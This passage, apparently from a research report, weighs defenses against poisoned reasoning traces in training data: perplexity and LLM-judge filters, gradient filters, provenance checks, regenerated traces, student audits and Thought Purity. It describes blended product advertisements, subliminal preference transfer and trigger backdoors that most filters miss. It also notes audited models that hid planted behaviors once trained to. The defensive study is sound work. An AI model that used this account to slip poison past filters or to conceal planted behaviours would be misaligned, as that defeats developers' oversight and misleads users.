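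The same paper reports a filter that flags examples the model still predicts badly after two passes through poisoned data. The chance that the filter rated a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one was 0.029 in one task and 0.000 in the other two. It therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but rated the clean examples as more suspicious. Reversing the filter would have caught nearly all the poisoned examples, but a developer would have needed to know in advance to reverse it.

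### Asking a language model to judge the reasoning

A language model can read each trace and judge whether its reasoning is consistent. Chaudhari and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace's consistency from 1 to 10. They gave it general instructions, since a real developer wouldn't know what the attacker had planted.

At a false positive rate of 2%, Gemini caught 4% of the poisoned traces. At 14%, it caught 41% of the traces with an appended passage, which is clearly better than guessing, and 18% of the blended ones. With only 100 traces in each group, the differences between 4% and 2% and between 18% and 14% could easily be chance. Gemini also tended to give blended traces lower scores when the planted text was about VPNs than when it was about chemistry, so a large change of subject leaves some sign.

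Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 to flag logical inconsistencies in the question, trace and answer together. They gave it 210 clean traces from s1K and 210 from each of their three poisoned sets. R1 flagged 98.6% of the traces that jumped between products of number sequences, 63.8% of those about intervals and 66.8% of those about subsequences. But it also flagged 43.9% of the clean traces.

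Unpoisoned traces also contain the features this judge was looking for. A reasoning model often tries an approach, expresses doubt about it and switches to another, and such traces are still useful for training. Some legitimate steps also look just like a planted jump to another problem. For example, a model can work out the fewest numbers to delete from a list so that the rest increase by first finding the longest increasing subsequence, which was another problem in the same poisoned set. To tell such a step from a planted jump, the judge has to check whether the trace returns to the original question afterward.

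Many of the clean traces that R1 flagged may have contained real mistakes, since many of s1K's answers are wrong. Its flags could therefore have correctly identified bad reasoning without helping to find poison.

Foerster and colleagues then asked R1 to sort the problems it had found in a set of 420 traces into groups, hoping that the poison would form a group of its own. The groups included 42 incorrect calculations, 28 contradictions and 35 mistakes about longest increasing subsequences. The last group came largely from the poison, but someone who didn't already know about the attack might think that this type of problem was just hard. The counts across all the groups add up to 331, although R1 had flagged only about 230 of the traces, so it either counted some more than once or miscounted.

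Each call took about 45 seconds, so checking the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts one after another would take 59 days. Foerster and colleagues consider this impractical for large datasets. But a developer who ran 100 calls at once could finish in about 14 hours, so the time is a smaller obstacle than the false alarms.

### Ten poisoned traces among a thousand

False alarms matter so much because nearly all of the traces are clean. The table applies the measured rates to a dataset of 1,000 traces, ten of them poisoned:

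| Filter and type of poison | Poisoned traces removed, of 10 | Clean traces removed, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, chemistry traces | 1.5 | 178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict cutoff | 0.4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, looser cutoff, appended | 4.1 | 139 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, looser cutoff, blended | 1.8 | 139 |
| R1, jumps between number sequences | 9.9 | 435 |
| R1, jumps between interval problems | 6.4 | 435 |

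If a share π of the traces is poisoned and the filter flags a share *t* of the poisoned traces and *f* of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged trace is poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For Gemini and the blended traces, the chance that a flagged trace is poisoned is 0.0018/0.1404, or 1.3%. The chance for a trace picked at random is 1%, so a flag is only weak evidence of poisoning. Filtering 1,000 traces leaves 860, of which about eight are poisoned, so the poisoning rate falls only from 1% to 0.95%. The perplexity filter would slightly raise the rate.

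To catch nine of the ten poisoned traces and have at least half of the flagged traces be poisoned, a developer would need a false positive rate no higher than about 0.9%. If the ten traces were in OpenThoughts, the rate would have to be below 0.008%.

A weak filter could still help someone decide which traces to read. At two minutes each, a person could skim the roughly 140 traces that Gemini flags in less than five hours. If each blended trace has an 18% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one of the ten is flagged is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. A reader who noticed the invented textbook in that trace could search the dataset for its title and find the rest. This would work only if the poisoned traces shared a phrase and the reader recognized the planted text as suspicious.

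### Newer models as judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 date from 2025, and much stronger models are now available. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either test with a stronger model, but two other studies give some idea of what to expect.

In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check a trace step by step and mark any step that doesn't follow from the question or the earlier steps. They designed the check to screen a model's output before anyone uses it, but a developer could also run it on a dataset. A verdict counted as correct only if the checker had also labeled every step correctly. On this measure, a trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 93.5% across three kinds of attack, while a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model not trained for the task scored between 32% and 42%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-Terra scored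 above 99% with instructions alone.

These results may not carry over to datasets like s1K. The test traces had only about seven steps, and false alarms accumulate with length. A checker that wrongly flags one step in 100 would clear 93% of clean traces with seven steps but only 13% of those with 200. Guo and colleagues also kept only examples on which two frontier models agreed, which probably removed the cases most likely to confuse a model like GPT-5.6-Terra. The planted steps were logically unsupported, whereas a blended trace that cites an invented book can still contain sound chemistry. The researchers also put overthinking attacks out of scope.

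In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses against a subtler poison. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it give very short answers to everyday instructions. They deleted the answers that seemed to reveal the preference and trained student models on the rest. The students acquired the preference even when they came from a different model family than the teacher.

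None of the defenses stopped the attack consistently. GPT-5.1 mini caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, even when told about the target and the method. A filter that compared word frequencies with those in a clean dataset caught about 5%, roughly the same as its false positive rate. Four filters that looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text also failed. When GPT-5.1 mini paraphrased every answer, the preference usually weakened but did not disappear.

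The judge could find cruder poison. In another dataset, it caught every example with an odd trigger word, at a false positive rate of 6%. But the researchers had already used GPT-5.1 mini to clean the poisoned data, checking each answer three times and deleting any that scored above zero. Their test therefore measured how well the model could find what it had already missed, and a different judge might do better. A reader could see some of the signal. The few answers the judge removed from the British dataset included a party checklist with "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love".

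The strength of this poison depended on its share of the data. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in clean data from other sources might therefore weaken the poison, even if nobody can tell which examples are poisoned. This may not help against a backdoor with a trigger, because the number of poisoned examples can then matter more than their share.

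In Draganov and colleagues' study of short answers, the preference passed on much better through open-ended requests than through questions with few reasonable answers, so mathematics traces may carry less of the preference.

### Measuring what an example would do to the model

Some methods examine how an example would change the model instead of how it reads. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that uses each example's gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would make the example more probable. The filter measures how evenly this change is spread across different directions, which tends to differ between backdoored and clean examples. In the paper's tests on question-answering data, it found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It also flagged some clean examples, and in several tests a competing method struck a better overall balance between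 catching poison and keeping clean data, though it missed some of the poison.

This is the best result for any filter covered here, but the tests did not use long reasoning traces. Most of a poisoned 7,000-token trace is ordinary reasoning, so its gradient may closely resemble a clean trace's. Testing the filter on Chaudhari and colleagues' traces would show how serious this problem is.

A related method estimates how much individual training examples influence a particular behavior, using the same kind of gradient product as the earlier comparison of traces and answers. The developer has to know which behavior to look for, so the method is more useful for tracing a known problem to its source than for finding an unknown one. It may also point to the wrong examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models sometimes correspond only weakly to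 the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) addresses a different problem, predicting before training whether a whole dataset will cause unwanted behavior. This approach might suit a trait spread thinly across many traces. The paper leaves identifying individual examples to future work.

### Recorded origin and new traces

A developer can check a dataset against a trusted copy without judging the reasoning. The publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the downloaded file gives a different code, the developer can compare the two copies line by line. This finds an advertisement blended into the reasoning as easily as a clumsy one. Reformatted or merged datasets need a record of every processing step since the original.

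When no clean copy of a dataset exists, a developer might check its traces against the model said to have produced them. If the traces are supposedly R1's, R1 should assign fairly high probabilities to most of their sentences. Liu and colleagues, who traced sentences in distilled models' outputs to their teachers, already use teacher and student probabilities to select training examples. Using their method to detect poison would be new, and it would have to distinguish an inserted advertisement from an unusual but genuine idea.

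The developer can also have a trusted model write new traces, as the s1K-1.1 team did with R1. Unlike a paraphraser, a model that sees only the question cannot copy text from the old trace. If it also sees the old answer, it may justify anything planted there.

Regenerating traces is practical. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote short reasoning summaries for existing questions and answers. It produced usable summaries for 1,915 of 2,674 examples on the first attempt and for 2,408 (90.1%) after a second. Regenerated traces can also work well as training data, as Wang found with programming traces. But no one appears to have measured an attack's success rate before and after regeneration.

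### Testing the student after training

Poison that a developer misses in the data may show up in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their student models questions such as what their favorite thing was, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged students with a constant preference for Ronald Reagan every time, and a clean model 30% of the time. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely separated either kind of student from the clean model.

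A developer who doesn't know the target has to test many possible targets. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes a search over roughly 24,000 candidate names and words, using a small language model to judge whether the tested model's responses about each are unusually negative. A similar search over products might reveal the VPN recommendation, provided the test questions were about privacy.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that models with planted behaviors often admitted to those behaviors when asked directly, until the researchers trained the models not to. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviors can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and may not apply to behaviors that arise naturally.

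Poison may also be detectable from the student's parameters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions, with a false positive rate of 2.2%. It caught 15 of 16 at a poisoning rate of 22% but only 11 of 16 at 4%, so it might well miss an attack that alters 1% of the data. A simple script did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

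### Thought Purity

In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist malicious reasoning instead of removing it from the data. They used reinforcement learning on questions with simulated attacks, rewarding the model for answering correctly, putting a warning before suspicious reasoning, and marking the harmful steps so that it could skip them.

They measured success by a cure rate, the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the training restored:

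$$\text{cure rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy after defense}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}-\text{accuracy under attack}}$$

These are four of the eight results for reasoning models, including the lowest and the highest:

| Model and test | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, with defense | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama student, letter puzzles | 61.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% | 1.4% |
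| DeepSeek's Llama student, GSM8K | 77.0% | 49.3% | 52.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 85.8% | 21.8% | 24.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA (factual reasoning) | 73.1% | 34.1% | 39.4% | 13.7% |

The defense also reduced how often the model gave the attacker's intended answer, by 2% to 40% of the original rate. The largest reduction was from 20% to 12%, on the letter puzzles. When only correct answers were rewarded, accuracy under attack fell in seven of the eight cases, so the extra rewards had some effect. But even with them, the models recovered less than a seventh of the accuracy they had lost.

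Hu and colleagues class Thought Purity as a training-time defense because it is applied during training. But it addresses BadChain, an attack that works through the prompt. Xue and colleagues did not test Thought Purity against poisoned training traces, and a model that has learned to recommend a VPN receives no suspicious prompt to trigger a warning.

### Ranking the options

Comparing the dataset with a trusted copy is the best option where such a copy exists. No published trial has tested this method against poisoned traces, but it works by finding differences from the copy, so it reliably catches any edit made after the copy was made. Regenerating the traces is the next best option. There is direct evidence that new traces can teach well, but regeneration's effect on poison rests on the argument that a model can't copy text it never sees.

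Questioning the trained student ranks third. Experiments support it well for behaviors that are always present, but it does poorly on behaviors that need a trigger. Gradient filters and step-by-step checkers have scored higher, but those tests used short examples that differ from the traces developers download. These two methods are the most promising ones to try on long poisoned traces, and s1K is small enough that a trial would take little compute.

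General-purpose judges did badly in that trial, at least in their 2025 versions, so they are best used to choose which traces a person should read. Perplexity did no better than chance on the blended and appended traces. Thought Purity ranks last because its benefits were small even against the attack it was built for.
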